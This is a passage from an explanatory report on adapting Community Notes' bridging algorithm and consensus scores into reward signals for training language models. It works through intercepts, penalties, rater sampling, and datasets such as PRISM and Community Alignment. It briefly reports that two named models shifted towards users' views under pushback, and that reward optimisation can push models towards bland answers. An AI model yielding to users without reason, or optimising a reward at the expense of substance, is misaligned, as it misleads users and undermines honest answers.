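Adding the equations gives $2i_n = 1.15$, so the intercept is 0.575 and the factor is 0.375. For Y, both equations equal 0.70, so the intercept is 0.70 and the factor is zero. The calculation doesn't use the camps' sizes, so Y would win even if A had 99% of the raters.

The intercept in this simple case is the equal-weight mean from the table, so it would also rank Z, which most of B reject, ahead of Y. The Community Notes formula requires only a high average of the two sides, despite its reputation for requiring agreement across the divide. The requirement becomes stricter near the top of the scale, because approval can't exceed 100%. An intercept of 0.90 requires at least 80% approval in each camp, whereas 0.70 is possible with 40% in one of them. This probably helps explain why Wojcik and colleagues found that the notes with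 the highest intercepts tended to have factors near zero.

The independence from camp size also depends on where zero lies on the line. Suppose the camps are just as far apart, but A is at +0.6 and B at −1.4, which puts the average rater at zero. The intercept of X becomes 0.725, the same as the plain mean, and X beats Y again. The ratings alone can't determine where zero should lie, because moving it and adjusting the intercepts to match leaves every prediction unchanged.

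### Penalties and few ratings

Regularisation settles it. The program minimises the squared errors of its predictions plus a charge for large numbers:

$$\text{squared errors} + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_n^2 + i_u^2) + 0.03\,(f_n^2 + f_u^2)$$

The original system penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors. The penalty on raters' factors pulls the zero point of the factor scale towards the average rater, and hence towards the larger camp. The heavier penalty on intercepts pulls it back towards the midpoint between the camps, provided the two camps are about equally generous in their ratings. The system's score is therefore probably much less sensitive to camp size than a plain mean, but not completely independent of it.

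The unequal penalties have a more important effect on notes that only one side has rated. Suppose only members of A have rated a note, and 95% of them approve. The ratings can't show whether the note is good or merely partisan, because any intercept and factor that add up to 0.95 fit them equally well. If both penalties were 0.03, the program would split the approval equally between the two numbers and give the note an intercept of 0.47. The actual penalty is lower for the factor, so the program attributes most of the approval to the factor and gives the note an intercept of only 0.15, which means the note can't score well until the other side approves of it too.

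The mix of raters therefore affects the score again. With the camps fixed at +1 and −1 and both penalties applied to every rating, Y scores 0.61 if half its raters come from each camp, 0.59 if they split 70 to 30, and 0.41 if they split 95 to 5. The same 70% approval produces a lower score when fewer of the ratings come from one camp. If a model is trained on these scores, its reward depends partly on who rates which answers.

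How far a small number of ratings pulls a score towards zero depends on a detail that the printed formula leaves unclear. If the program charges for the intercept once per rating, the charge grows in step with the evidence, and a unanimously approved note from two equal camps gets an intercept of 0.87 whether it has six ratings or 600. If it charges once per note, the charge stays the same while the evidence grows. A common way of programming this is to average the errors over ratings and the charges over notes. In the data that Wojcik and colleagues used, each note had 18 ratings on average, so the charge would come to 0.15 × 18 = 2.7 times the squared intercept. The score of a unanimously approved note with $n$ ratings would then be

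$$i_n = \frac{n}{n+2.7}$$

or 0.69 with six ratings, 0.88 with 20 and 0.97 with 100. In effect, each note starts with 2.7 imaginary unhelpful ratings. Polis is more even-handed, since its imaginary votes include one in favour.

Wojcik and colleagues chose the low starting point because they cared more about keeping bad notes off the platform than about showing every good one, and because they had very little data per note. Before filtering, half the notes had four ratings or fewer. The team kept only notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten. They used one factor because adding a second reduced the error on ratings held back for testing by only a little, from 0.076 to 0.073. One factor can represent only one line of disagreement, so any other split among the raters ends up as noise or in the intercept.

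The program then ran twice. After the first run, it dropped raters who had matched the provisional verdicts on fewer than 66% of the early ratings it could check, along with contributors whose own notes had done badly. This removed about half of the raters and ratings, and the second run produced the final scores. The filter is reasonable against careless raters, but it also removes people who sincerely and repeatedly disagree with the outcome, even though the system is supposed to depend on them.

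In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) object that the model, after accounting for ideology, gives all remaining raters equal influence on the estimate of quality, whether or not they are careful. They argue that this slows consensus and exposes the score to noisy or strategic raters. Their proposed replacement is meant to need fewer ratings and be harder to manipulate.

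### From score to status

Under the original thresholds, a note had Helpful status if its intercept was 0.40 or more and Not Helpful status if its intercept was −0.08 or less. Notes in between stayed in Needs More Ratings. The intercept is added to $\mu$ and the rater's leniency, so 0.40 doesn't mean that 40% of people approve.

X still uses 0.40 as its standard bar for Helpful status. The bar rises to 0.50 for notes whose critics keep giving the same reason. A note that already has the status loses it only if its score falls at least 0.01 below the bar, which prevents some flickering. The cut-off for Not Helpful status now depends on how partisan the note is:

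$$i_n \le -0.05 - 0.8\,|f_n|$$

Community Notes rates a note "Not Helpful" if its intercept, which measures helpfulness after adjusting for raters' viewpoints, is below a threshold. The threshold is −0.05 for a note with a viewpoint factor of zero and −0.45 for a more partisan note with a factor of 0.5, so partisan notes tend to stay undecided.

Another rule uses a separate average for each side. According to the Community Notes documentation from March 2025, a note gets Not Helpful status if each side has at least three raters, the note's average helpfulness is at most 0.4 both among raters with positive factors and among those with negative factors, and the average of those two figures is at most 0.3. A note averaging 0.4 on one side and 0.2 on the other would get that status, but a note averaging 0.4 on both would not. Answer X would not get it either, because A likes the answer so much.

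Finally, X updated its documentation that month to say that every note that qualifies as Helpful goes through a waiting period of at least 30 minutes, and up to 180 if a second model predicts that the note will lose that status. The second model's inputs include how the ratings divide between people with factors above 0.3, below −0.3 and in between. This model can delay a note, but the matrix factorisation determines the note's final status.

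Some evidence suggests that the intercept works better than counting votes. In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users and compared notes picked by the intercept with notes picked by the old rule of 84% helpful ratings. Compared with people who saw no note, those who saw a note picked by the old rule were 22% less likely to agree with the misleading post, and those who saw a note picked by the intercept were 41% less likely. Democrats also found the intercept's selection about 3 percentage points more helpful than the baselines, and Republicans found it about 10 points more helpful.

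The 41% figure probably overstates the new method's effect. The team used this survey to choose among several candidate algorithms, and the top scorer in such a comparison usually owes part of its lead to luck. In a second survey with fresh notes, the drop in agreement was about 26%. Some of the difference may be because that survey also included notes below the threshold for Helpful status. The second survey also didn't test the old rule. So the advantage over a simple supermajority is likely real, but its size is uncertain.

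### What social choice theory adds

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. It tests voting rules against axioms, which are conditions a reasonable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to reward models. One axiom, Pareto optimality, requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Another, pairwise majority consistency, requires the scores to follow the majority on every pair of answers whenever a single ranking can do so. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that the standard Bradley-Terry method and a broad family of similar methods can violate both axioms.

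A reward model can get a unanimous preference wrong because it doesn't store a separate score for each answer. In the paper's analysis, the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and all answers share the same weights. The weights that best fit thousands of divided comparisons may therefore favour the worse answer in a pair on which everyone agrees.

All four rules in the table respect unanimity if they use the true approval figures, because an answer that does better in every camp also has a higher mean, minimum and product. This is no longer guaranteed when the figures are estimated. A note that everybody would approve gets a low intercept if only one side has rated it. A separate reward model for each camp would use the same weights to score every answer, so it could also repeat the same mistake across answers within that camp.

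A consensus score, however, deliberately violates majority consistency. If the members of A prefer X to Y, X wins the vote by 70 to 30, and a rule that picks Y overrules the majority. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that ordinary RLHF aggregates preferences sensibly, but it doesn't particularly support bridging. Developers who choose a consensus score have to defend the departure from majority rule on other grounds, such as accuracy or fairness to the smaller camp.

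In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average benefit users can lose from ordinary training. They assume each user has their own Bradley-Terry scores and define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit any model could deliver to the average benefit of the tuned model. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 10 means users could get only a tenth of the possible benefit.

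Distortion depends on how sharply users' choices reflect their preferences, denoted $s$. When $s$ is large, RLHF has a distortion of at least about $s$, even without the penalty for drifting from the original model. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with $s$, or without limit, depending on which pairs of answers the developers chose to compare. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a model whose answers win at least half of the comparisons, on average, against those of any rival model. It keeps distortion to about $s/2$, the best guarantee possible for any method that relies on such comparisons.

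The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that comparisons can't reliably recover the average benefit didn't establish the size of the loss. The distortion results show that it can be very large in the worst case, but they don't predict the loss for any real model. They also measure average benefit, which consensus rules don't try to maximise. If approval measures benefit, choosing Y over X lowers the average from 0.725 to 0.70, a small loss compared with B's gain from 0.20 to 0.70. In the example with the 1% camp, the lowest-camp rule cut the average to a ninth. On this evidence the product looks like a safer starting point than the minimum, though nobody has compared the two in training with real camps.

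### Questions of value

A more basic objection is that some questions shouldn't have a consensus answer. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish finding one broadly acceptable response from representing what people think. Their example is whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model could set out the main positions people hold (Overton pluralism). It could answer from a stated point of view, such as that of someone with limited mobility (steerable pluralism). Or it could give each answer as often as the population does, say 50%, 30% and 20% of the time (distributional pluralism).

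A consensus score rewards none of these directly. A proposal to expand car-free streets with exemptions might score well because few people would hate it, even if only 30% of residents want it. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to raise the predicted intercept would quickly settle on something safe and bland.

However, a model can match the population overall and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one with 80% in favour of an option and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall figure of 50% right. So even developers who reject consensus have a reason to keep the groups' judgements separate.

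Vishwarupe and colleagues take the objection further. Drawing on philosophers such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, they argue that disagreement about values should stay visible in each conversation. If a user says that inheritance is plainly unjust, the model should present this as one reasonable view among several (they call this scoping) and mention what counts against it (signalling). If the user pushes back, the model should change its position only for a reason, such as new evidence or a value it had overlooked, and not because the user is annoyed (repair).

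In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both moved considerably towards the user's view and scored poorly on repair. These results depend on a scoring guide for what counts as a principled change, which the team acknowledges is open to dispute. Their point about training is harder to dispute. Raters would have to judge whole conversations to assess repair, because it concerns the step from one reply to the next. A consensus score built on ratings of single answers would miss it, however well the panel represents both camps.

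The best reply is that consensus suits the way Community Notes uses it. A note adds factual context to a post, and the system has to decide whether to show it. People who disagree about immigration can still agree that a photograph comes from another country, and treating its origin as a matter of opinion does little to help readers. Wu and Bodhwani also accept that combining judgements can be useful when a system must choose one action. An assistant is in much the same position when asked for the date of a vote or the contents of a bill.

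On questions of value, developers could still use a consensus score if they asked raters in each camp to judge whether an answer describes their own position fairly, and rewarded answers that both camps judge fair. An answer that laid out the dispute well might then have approval figures like Y's, while a vague compromise would do badly because neither camp would recognise its position in it. This method risks false balance, because a camp that is wrong about a fact may approve only of answers that present the fact as disputed.

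Someone also has to decide which questions are factual, and many are mixed. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is partly a question of evidence, but whether the trade-off is worth it is a value judgment, and users tend to ask both at once. The camps may disagree about which questions count as factual, and none of the rules above resolves that disagreement.

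## Recruiting raters who represent the disagreement

Every consensus rule can count objections only from the raters in its pool. If nobody from a camp is in the pool, an answer that only that camp would reject will look like one everyone accepts.

### Whose disagreement

Developers first have to decide which population the raters should represent, such as the model's users, the adults of one country, or everyone the model's answers affect. Each choice produces different camps. American evangelicals would be a large camp in an American pool and a tiny one in a worldwide pool. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a national average and a figure for one age group are different targets even if both come from the same survey.

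Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how much the choice of raters matters. They drew panels from a group of Americans, roughly matched to the census, whose ratings covered 21 language models. They took the model each panel rated highest on average and measured how well it suited everyone else. Panels of 10 or 20 people were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that the population liked less. Panels of 100 men also made worse picks for the population than panels of 100 drawn from the whole group.

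Panels of 100 white people picked models that seemed to suit the population as a whole better than mixed panels' picks did, but those models left non-white people worse off. Anyone who checked only the overall average would have missed this loss. The panels chose between finished models by average rating, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a consensus score or in training.

### Camps from demographics or from past ratings

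Developers can form camps by asking raters for their age, religion, party and so on, and grouping them by their answers. These groups are easy to understand, and developers can compare their sizes with a census. But people in the same group often disagree, and Wu and Bodhwani think such labels are better for defining and auditing a population than for assuming that a group has one viewpoint.

The groups also shrink quickly as raters are divided by more traits. Splitting 1,000 raters by two genders, four age bands and five religions leaves an average of 25 people per group. If half of a group that size approve of an answer, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for a group of 500. Finer groups can reveal more disagreement, but past some point the differences between them are mostly noise.

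Community Notes instead sorts raters into camps by their past ratings, which requires no personal information. The division it finds affects ratings, whether or not it matches a category on a form. In practice, the division looks political. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field study of AI-written notes, treats raters with a negative viewpoint factor as left-leaning and those with a positive factor as right-leaning.

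A single factor finds only the largest division in the pool, though, and a little algebra shows what "largest" means. Suppose a share $p$ of raters votes as a bloc against everyone else on $m$ of the notes. The variation in ratings that this split accounts for is proportional to

$$m \times p(1-p)$$

If raters split in several unrelated ways, the factor will roughly follow the split that contributes the most total variance. An even split contributes 0.25 per note and a split of 10 to 90 contributes 0.09, so the smaller group would have to disagree with the rest on nearly three times as many notes for the factor to follow that split instead.

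Suppose this 10% is a religious minority spread evenly across left and right, and all its members find an answer insulting while everyone else approves of it. Approval is then 90% in both camps, so the answer scores 0.90 under the lowest-camp rule and 0.81 under the product rule, and counts as a success under both. If the minority were its own camp, the lowest-camp score would be zero.

Wojcik and colleagues found that a second factor barely improved their predictions, but they measured the average error over all notes, which would hardly change if a second division mattered a great deal on only a few. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the disagreement among X's raters in two dimensions. Community Notes also has a topic model for notes on certain subjects. Since March 2025, it has given notes more time if they qualify as Helpful before the topic model has enough ratings for a confident estimate.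 A model fitted to one subject could detect a division that the main factor misses, as long as people on both sides of that division rate notes.

The raters' division also has to be relevant to the question they are rating. In the interview about the design of Community Notes, Baxter says that the algorithm "almost works better in a polarized setting", because people accept notes with weaker writing or sources on topics where everyone agrees. A panel split by politics therefore protects less against weak answers about medicine or home repair, where left and right may be equally easy to please.

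Neither demographic categories nor factors learned from ratings can reveal the views of people who never joined. Demographic records at least show that a group is missing, whereas a learned factor describes only the people who supplied ratings. A sensible compromise would be to score answers using groups learned from the ratings and use demographic data to check who is missing, though this requires asking raters for information that Community Notes does not need.

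### How many ratings each answer needs

Even if the pool is well balanced, the few people who rate a given answer may not be. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the pool and $n$ raters are drawn from the pool at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is $(1-p)^n$. The chance that exactly one does is $n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}$.

If ten raters are drawn at random for each answer, a group that makes up 20% of the pool will have no rater on 10.7% of answers ($0.8^{10}$) and exactly one on 26.8%. The group therefore has at most one rater on 37.6% of answers. One is little better than none, since a single rater may be careless or untypical of the group.

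| Random ratings per answer | 20% group: no raters | 20% group: one at most | 5% group: no raters | 5% group: one at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 37.6% | 59.9% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 6.9% | 35.8% | 73.6% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 21.5% | 55.4% |

If a group makes up 20% of raters, it takes 30 random ratings to have a 95% chance of getting at least three from that group. Half of the early Birdwatch notes received four or fewer ratings, and a random sample of four would include no one from the group 41% of the time.

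Quotas are a cheaper way to ensure that both camps rate every answer. If developers already know each rater's camp, they can ask five people from each of the two camps to rate each answer. But five people may not represent their camp accurately. Suppose 70% of a camp would approve of one answer and 50% would approve of another, and a different five members rate each. The less popular answer gets more approvals about 16% of the time and ties about 20% of the time. With 30 members rating each answer, the chance that the less popular one wins or ties falls to about 7%.

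A reward model can average out some of this noise because it learns from thousands of answers at once. But if the whole budget goes to buying one rating for each of 10,000 answers, instead of ten for each of 1,000, no answer has ratings from two camps, and the reward model has to infer their agreement from ratings of different answers. The problem is worst when the camps are learned from the ratings, since matrix factorisation places raters by comparing their verdicts on the same items. It seems better to have many raters judge a shared core of answers and few judge the rest.

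### Volunteers and the people who don't volunteer

The arithmetic above assumes that raters are chosen at random. Volunteers decide whether to join, which posts to read and which notes to rate, and any of these decisions may depend on their opinions.

Suppose 5% of a camp volunteers, and 70% of the volunteers approve of an answer, but only 50% of the other members would. True approval in the camp is $0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.50$, or 51%. A million ratings from the volunteers would still give 70%, only with more decimal places. Bridging won't correct this if the volunteers in both camps differ from the absentees in the same way, for instance by caring more about sources. (For accuracy, this particular bias might even help.)

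The Community Notes pilot started with 500 people and for a long time had between 1,000 and 10,000. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, counted about 1.3 million raters and 184 million ratings up to December 2025. About 20% of the raters had given about 80% of the ratings. *Two Fault Lines* similarly reports that the most active 1% of raters gave 23.1% of ratings and the most active 10% gave 61.5%. Each person can rate a given note only once, so the most active raters gain their influence by rating many notes and by supplying most of the data that determines where the viewpoint scale lies.

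Raters also tend to return to posts by the same people. In Nudo and colleagues' data, the number of different authors whose posts a typical rater had dealt with levelled off at about 430, compared with 970 when the researchers shuffled the authors at random. The people who rate a note on a famous politician's post are therefore far from a random sample of contributors.

Contributors are anonymous, so researchers have to guess their politics. Nudo and colleagues used 18 million ratings of notes on posts by accounts that other researchers had labelled Democratic or Republican. If someone rated a note helpful when it called a Republican's post misleading, the rating counted as siding against Republicans. They combined these ratings into a score for each rater with at least 30 ratings, from −1 (always siding with Democrats) to +1 (always siding with Republicans). The average was −0.08, so the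 pool was close to balanced overall. The most active tenth of raters was much more divided and leaned Republican.

This measure can't separate party loyalty from judgement, so a careful rater who happened to see more false posts from one party would look partisan. It also places everyone on an American political scale, which isn't much use for a note about a Brazilian election.

Less is known about raters by country. X said early on that it would add contributors country by country because of "important nuances in each market". *Two Fault Lines* reports that the number of ratings per note varies several-fold between language communities, and that a note's chance of publication depends strongly on this number. Two equally good notes in different languages may therefore differ in their chance of publication just because one community has more active raters.

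To see how much depends on the busiest people, Nudo and colleagues reran X's published algorithm without them. Removing the ten most active raters reduced the number of notes with Helpful status from 152,565 to 147,978. The old and new lists overlapped by 95.4%, which implies that about 5,800 notes lost the status and about 1,200 others gained it. Without the 10,000 most active, the overlap was 86.6% for Helpful notes and 69.6% for Not Helpful ones. (10,000 is about 0.8% of the raters, not the 0.007% that the paper gives.)

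That's a lot of influence for ten people, but the paper's claim that outcomes "often" depend on a few dozen users is too strong, since the great majority of Helpful notes survived. Removing the busiest raters also removes a great many ratings, so some of the changes may come from having less data. Nudo and colleagues didn't run the obvious control of removing the same number of ratings at random.

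### Checking volunteers against a random sample

X itself recruits some raters by showing contributors a tab with up to ten posts whose notes need ratings, and by sometimes sending them alerts asking for help. According to *Needs Your Help ranking*, part of X's Community Notes documentation, the alerts go to a random selection of contributors, excluding the note's author and anyone who has already rated the note.

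People who find a note on their own may have gone looking for it, or someone may have sent them to it, but nobody can arrange to be in a random sample. In an announcement about resistance to manipulation, X describes checking whether notes about to get Helpful status score significantly lower with randomly sampled raters. A large gap suggests that a note's score depends on the particular people who found it.

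The gap needed for significance depends on how many random raters respond. Suppose 70% of ordinary raters approve a note, and a result is significant if chance would produce it no more than 5% of the time. With ten random raters, at most four could approve for the gap to be significant. With 30, the limit would be 16, or 53%. A small random sample can therefore reveal that one side has rushed to support a note, but not that a note is modestly overrated.

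The random sample has its own biases. X draws it from people who have already joined, so it can't represent those who haven't, and recipients can limit how often they get alerts or ignore the ones they get. X also selects the notes, favouring those whose authors have a good record and those on recent posts that it expects to spread widely. It takes into account whether the first raters liked a note, so the early volunteers help decide which notes reach a wider group. This is reasonable if the aim is to publish good notes quickly, but it would be a drawback for training data, because a reward model also needs to learn what both camps dislike.

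### Datasets built for disagreement

An AI developer can avoid many of these problems by paying people to rate, and two public datasets show how far this has got.

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in late 2023 from 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries, recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific. In Britain and the United States they set quotas of 300 people each, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many crowdworkers wouldn't dominate. Participants talked to language models about subjects they chose, some deliberately controversial, and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

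The ratings depended heavily on who gave them. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using random samples of 100 people, any of the top ten had a fair chance of coming first. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. But participants tended to agree on priorities, rating the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, with little spread. This is mildly encouraging for consensus on factual answers, although people who all value accuracy can still disagree about what is accurate.

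*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta. Raters picked the best of four answers to prompts they wrote themselves or to prompts that many other raters also judged.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
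| Raters in subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | 473 (UK and US) | 2,215 (all five countries) |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters most for a consensus score. In PRISM, only the person who wrote a prompt rated the answers to it. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven irreligious people, and preferences still differed within them. But no two people rated the same answers, so the data can't directly show agreement between camps. PRISM's design also matches the condition under which Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy. PRISM is still useful for other purposes, and *PRISM-X* (2026) builds on it to study models fine-tuned for individual users.

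Community Alignment's shared prompts make it a much better starting point, but ten raters per prompt is still few. If each shared prompt had exactly ten raters drawn at random, a group making up 20% of the pool would have no rater on about 277 of the 2,582 prompts. Both balanced subsets are balanced only on age, gender and ethnicity, not party, so anyone who wants agreement between left and right would have to identify those groups from the ratings or ask raters about their politics.

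Zhang and colleagues also found a problem that better recruiting can't solve. They had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose between answers the team had prepared to express opposing values, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning, or economic security against self-expression. Opinions within each country varied widely. But when 21 language models answered the same everyday prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. Four answers drawn from one model in the usual way included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average.

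Raters' choices can reveal a disagreement over values only if the answers differ in those values. If a religious and a secular rater both see four secular answers, they may pick the same one, and the data will show agreement even though their values differ. Asking one model to write all four answers together, so that they represent diverse values, raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%.

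Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of answer sets to tune models towards particular values. Fine-tuning on ordinary sets hardly changed the models, whereas fine-tuning on the varied sets produced answers that beat the original model's about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o, not human raters, chose the preferred answers and judged the results. That makes for a fair comparison of the two kinds of sets, but it doesn't test whether people in the real camps would be satisfied.

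### Evidence that a pool is representative enough

Matching the census on age, gender and ethnicity is weak evidence that a pool of raters represents the public's disagreements, because the pool could still consist entirely of people who enjoy arguing online. Comparing part of a pool with the whole doesn't show that the pool represents the public either. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* based its main analysis on raters who had judged every note on a post, and found that their viewpoint factors and leniency closely matched those of the full pool. This is a good reason to think the smaller group represents Community Notes raters, but the public may differ from both.

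The more direct test is to have outsiders rate the same answers. Developers would draw a random sample from the population they named at the start, including people who would never volunteer, and compare its approval figures with the pool's within each camp. With 100 outsiders from each camp, the margin of error on a single answer is at most about 10 points. The figures needn't match exactly, because training depends on which of two answers is chosen. Developers should count how often the outsiders would reverse that choice, and decide beforehand how many reversals they can accept.

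Some answers in this test should be likely to divide people in ways the camps don't capture. If the camps are left and right, the developers could check approval among religious minorities or people without degrees. They could also rescore the answers without the busiest raters' ratings, then again with the same number of ratings removed at random, a control that the Community Notes simulation lacked.

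The closest thing to such a test so far is Wojcik and colleagues' 2021 survey, in which the volunteers' choices carried over to Democrats and Republicans outside the pool. But it covered only two American parties, when the pool was a tiny fraction of its present size. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent test for a chat assistant, which would have to include the people most likely to be missing from the ratings.

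## Turning ratings into a training reward

Suppose a developer tunes a model on 20,000 prompts and the model writes eight answers to each. Having 30 people rate every answer would take 4.8 million ratings, or about 40 years of full-time work at a minute each. The developer also can't collect the ratings in advance, because the model's answers change during training. RLCF therefore relies on a reward model, as ordinary RLHF does, but RLCF's reward model has to predict who would approve of an answer as well as how many people would.

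### The procedure

Li and colleagues name an existing system, Supernotes, as the pattern for the prediction step. It merges several proposed notes on a post into one that people on both sides should accept. Combining their sketch with the description by De and colleagues gives this procedure:

| Step | Data | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect ratings | Texts, and raters from different camps | Records of who gave which text which verdict |
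| 2. Place the raters | All the records | A viewpoint factor and a leniency for each rater |
| 3. Train a predictor | The records and the raters' numbers | The probability of each verdict, for any rater and any text |
| 4. Score a new text | The text and a random set of raters | One predicted rating per rater, then an expected note intercept |
| 5. Tune the language model | Prompts, several answers to each, and their scores | New weights |
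| 6. Go back to people | A sample of the tuned model's answers | Fresh ratings, which go into step 1 |

In Community Notes, each record contains a post, a note, a rater and a verdict, sometimes with tags such as "Argumentative or biased language". Li and colleagues would also let raters comment in their own words, so that a rater who likes a note but finds its statistic out of date could say so. For a chat assistant, the prompt would replace the post and the answer would replace the note.

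The second step is the matrix factorisation that Community Notes already runs. For the third step, De and colleagues turned each post and each note into a list of 512 numbers, using an OpenAI model that gives similar texts similar numbers, and added the rater's factor and leniency. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of each verdict from these 1,026 numbers. They used the earliest 80% of 2.1 million ratings of English-language notes for training and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

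The fourth step produces a simulated jury, a set of predicted ratings used in place of real ones. In the earlier example, 95% of camp A and 20% of camp B approve of answer X. For a typical rater from A, the predictor might give "helpful" a probability of 0.90 and "somewhat helpful" 0.10. Community Notes counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, so the expected rating is 0.95. For a rater from B, the probabilities might be 0.15 for "helpful", 0.10 for "somewhat helpful" and 0.75 for "not helpful", giving an expected rating of 0.20.

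To turn the jury's ratings into an intercept, the program subtracts the global term and each juror's leniency, plots what is left against the jurors' viewpoint factors, and fits a straight line. If juror $j$ has factor $f_j$ and adjusted rating $e_j$, and bars denote averages over the jury, then

$$\hat f_n = \frac{\sum_j (f_j-\bar f)(e_j-\bar e)}{\sum_j (f_j-\bar f)^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat i_n = \bar e - \hat f_n\,\bar f$$

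The slope $\hat f_n$ is the text's factor, and $\hat i_n$, the height of the line at zero, is the expected note intercept. With the camps at +1 and −1 and the other terms at zero, the intercepts are the same as before, 0.575 for X and 0.70 for Y, the answer that 70% of each camp approve. A large random jury will have members on both sides, so the score can't drop just because one side hasn't rated the text, as it can in the live system.

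In the fifth step, the expected intercept replaces $r(x,y)$ in the RLHF formula, and the penalty for drifting from the original model stays. With $\beta$ at 0.1, perfect tuning would multiply the odds of Y against X by $e^{(0.70-0.575)/0.1}$, or about 3.5. If the original model produced the two equally often, the tuned model would produce Y 78% of the time. To keep the model from settling into one bland style, Li and colleagues suggest an extra reward for notes with a new style, framing or line of research. They don't say how to measure novelty or how large the extra reward should be.

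The last step matters more for an assistant than for Community Notes. Under the plan for notes, people still rate every note before the public sees it, so a bad prediction mostly wastes some raters' time. An assistant's answers go straight to the user, so its developers would have to compare predicted and actual approval in each camp on a regular sample, and stop to retrain the predictor if, for example, it predicted that 70% of B would approve and only 40% did.

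### Why predict ratings before the score

A simpler design would train the reward model directly on the note intercepts. Li and colleagues briefly reject this option without explaining why, but there are several good reasons to do so.

An answer that 57.5% of each camp approve has the same intercept as X, so a model trained on intercepts gets the same label for both, with no information about who objected to each. A model trained on ratings predicts that most of B dislike X, and its predictions work with any of the consensus rules. Under the lowest-camp rule, the evenly liked answer scores 0.575 and X scores 0.20. Developers could change the rule without collecting new data or retraining the predictor.

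There are also far more ratings than scores. By October 2024, according to De and colleagues, Community Notes had more than 1.28 million notes and 78.8 million ratings, or about 60 ratings per note. Many of the scores are also misleading, because a note that only one camp has rated gets a low intercept even if all those raters approved it. A model trained on intercepts would learn to treat such a note as poor, while a model trained on ratings would learn only that people of a certain viewpoint liked it.

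The drawback is that a predictor trained on single ratings isn't optimized for the final score. Its random errors mostly cancel over a large jury, but an error that affects a whole camp doesn't. If the predictor overestimates approval in B by 10 points, the intercept will be 5 points too high regardless of the jury's size. Li and colleagues don't compare the two designs, so the case for predicting ratings first rests on these arguments, not a test.

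### Choosing texts by predicted approval

Parts of the procedure have been in use for some years. The earliest system covered here comes from the AI company DeepMind. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) tried to generate statements that a divided group would endorse. British participants in groups of four or five wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then drafted statements for the group, and each participant rated every draft from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality. The whole study involved 3,211 participants in 746 groups and cost about £46,000.

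Bakker and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how strongly a person would agree with a draft, given what that person had written. To combine the predictions for a group, they used a family of welfare functions, which economists use to turn individual benefits into one figure for society. The family ranges from the mean to the least satisfied person's score, with a version of the product rule in between. In the main tests, Chinchilla wrote 16 drafts and the program picked the one with the highest mean predicted agreement.

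The team fine-tuned Chinchilla on drafts whose quality ratings averaged 6 or more. They ignored agreement at that stage to keep a range of positions to choose from later. They used predicted agreement mainly to select outputs, and it affected the model's weights only indirectly, by helping to decide which drafts participants saw in the second of two training rounds.

Participants preferred the chosen statements to those from a Chinchilla model that was prompted but not fine-tuned more than 70% of the time. Most of that gain seems to have come from fine-tuning for quality. In the team's regression on agreement ratings, fine-tuning added 0.40 over prompting with examples, and choosing among 16 drafts added a further 0.12, a small but probably real effect ($p=0.011$).

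To check that the statements weren't just agreeable to anyone, the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the drafting. Those members rated their agreement with the resulting statements about half a point lower on the seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same. So the statements depended on what particular people had written.

The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference, either to average agreement or to the least satisfied member. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of consensus rules with real raters, but it was a weak test of whether the rule matters. On about half the questions, everyone in the group was on the same side to begin with, and 16 drafts from one model may not have offered much choice.

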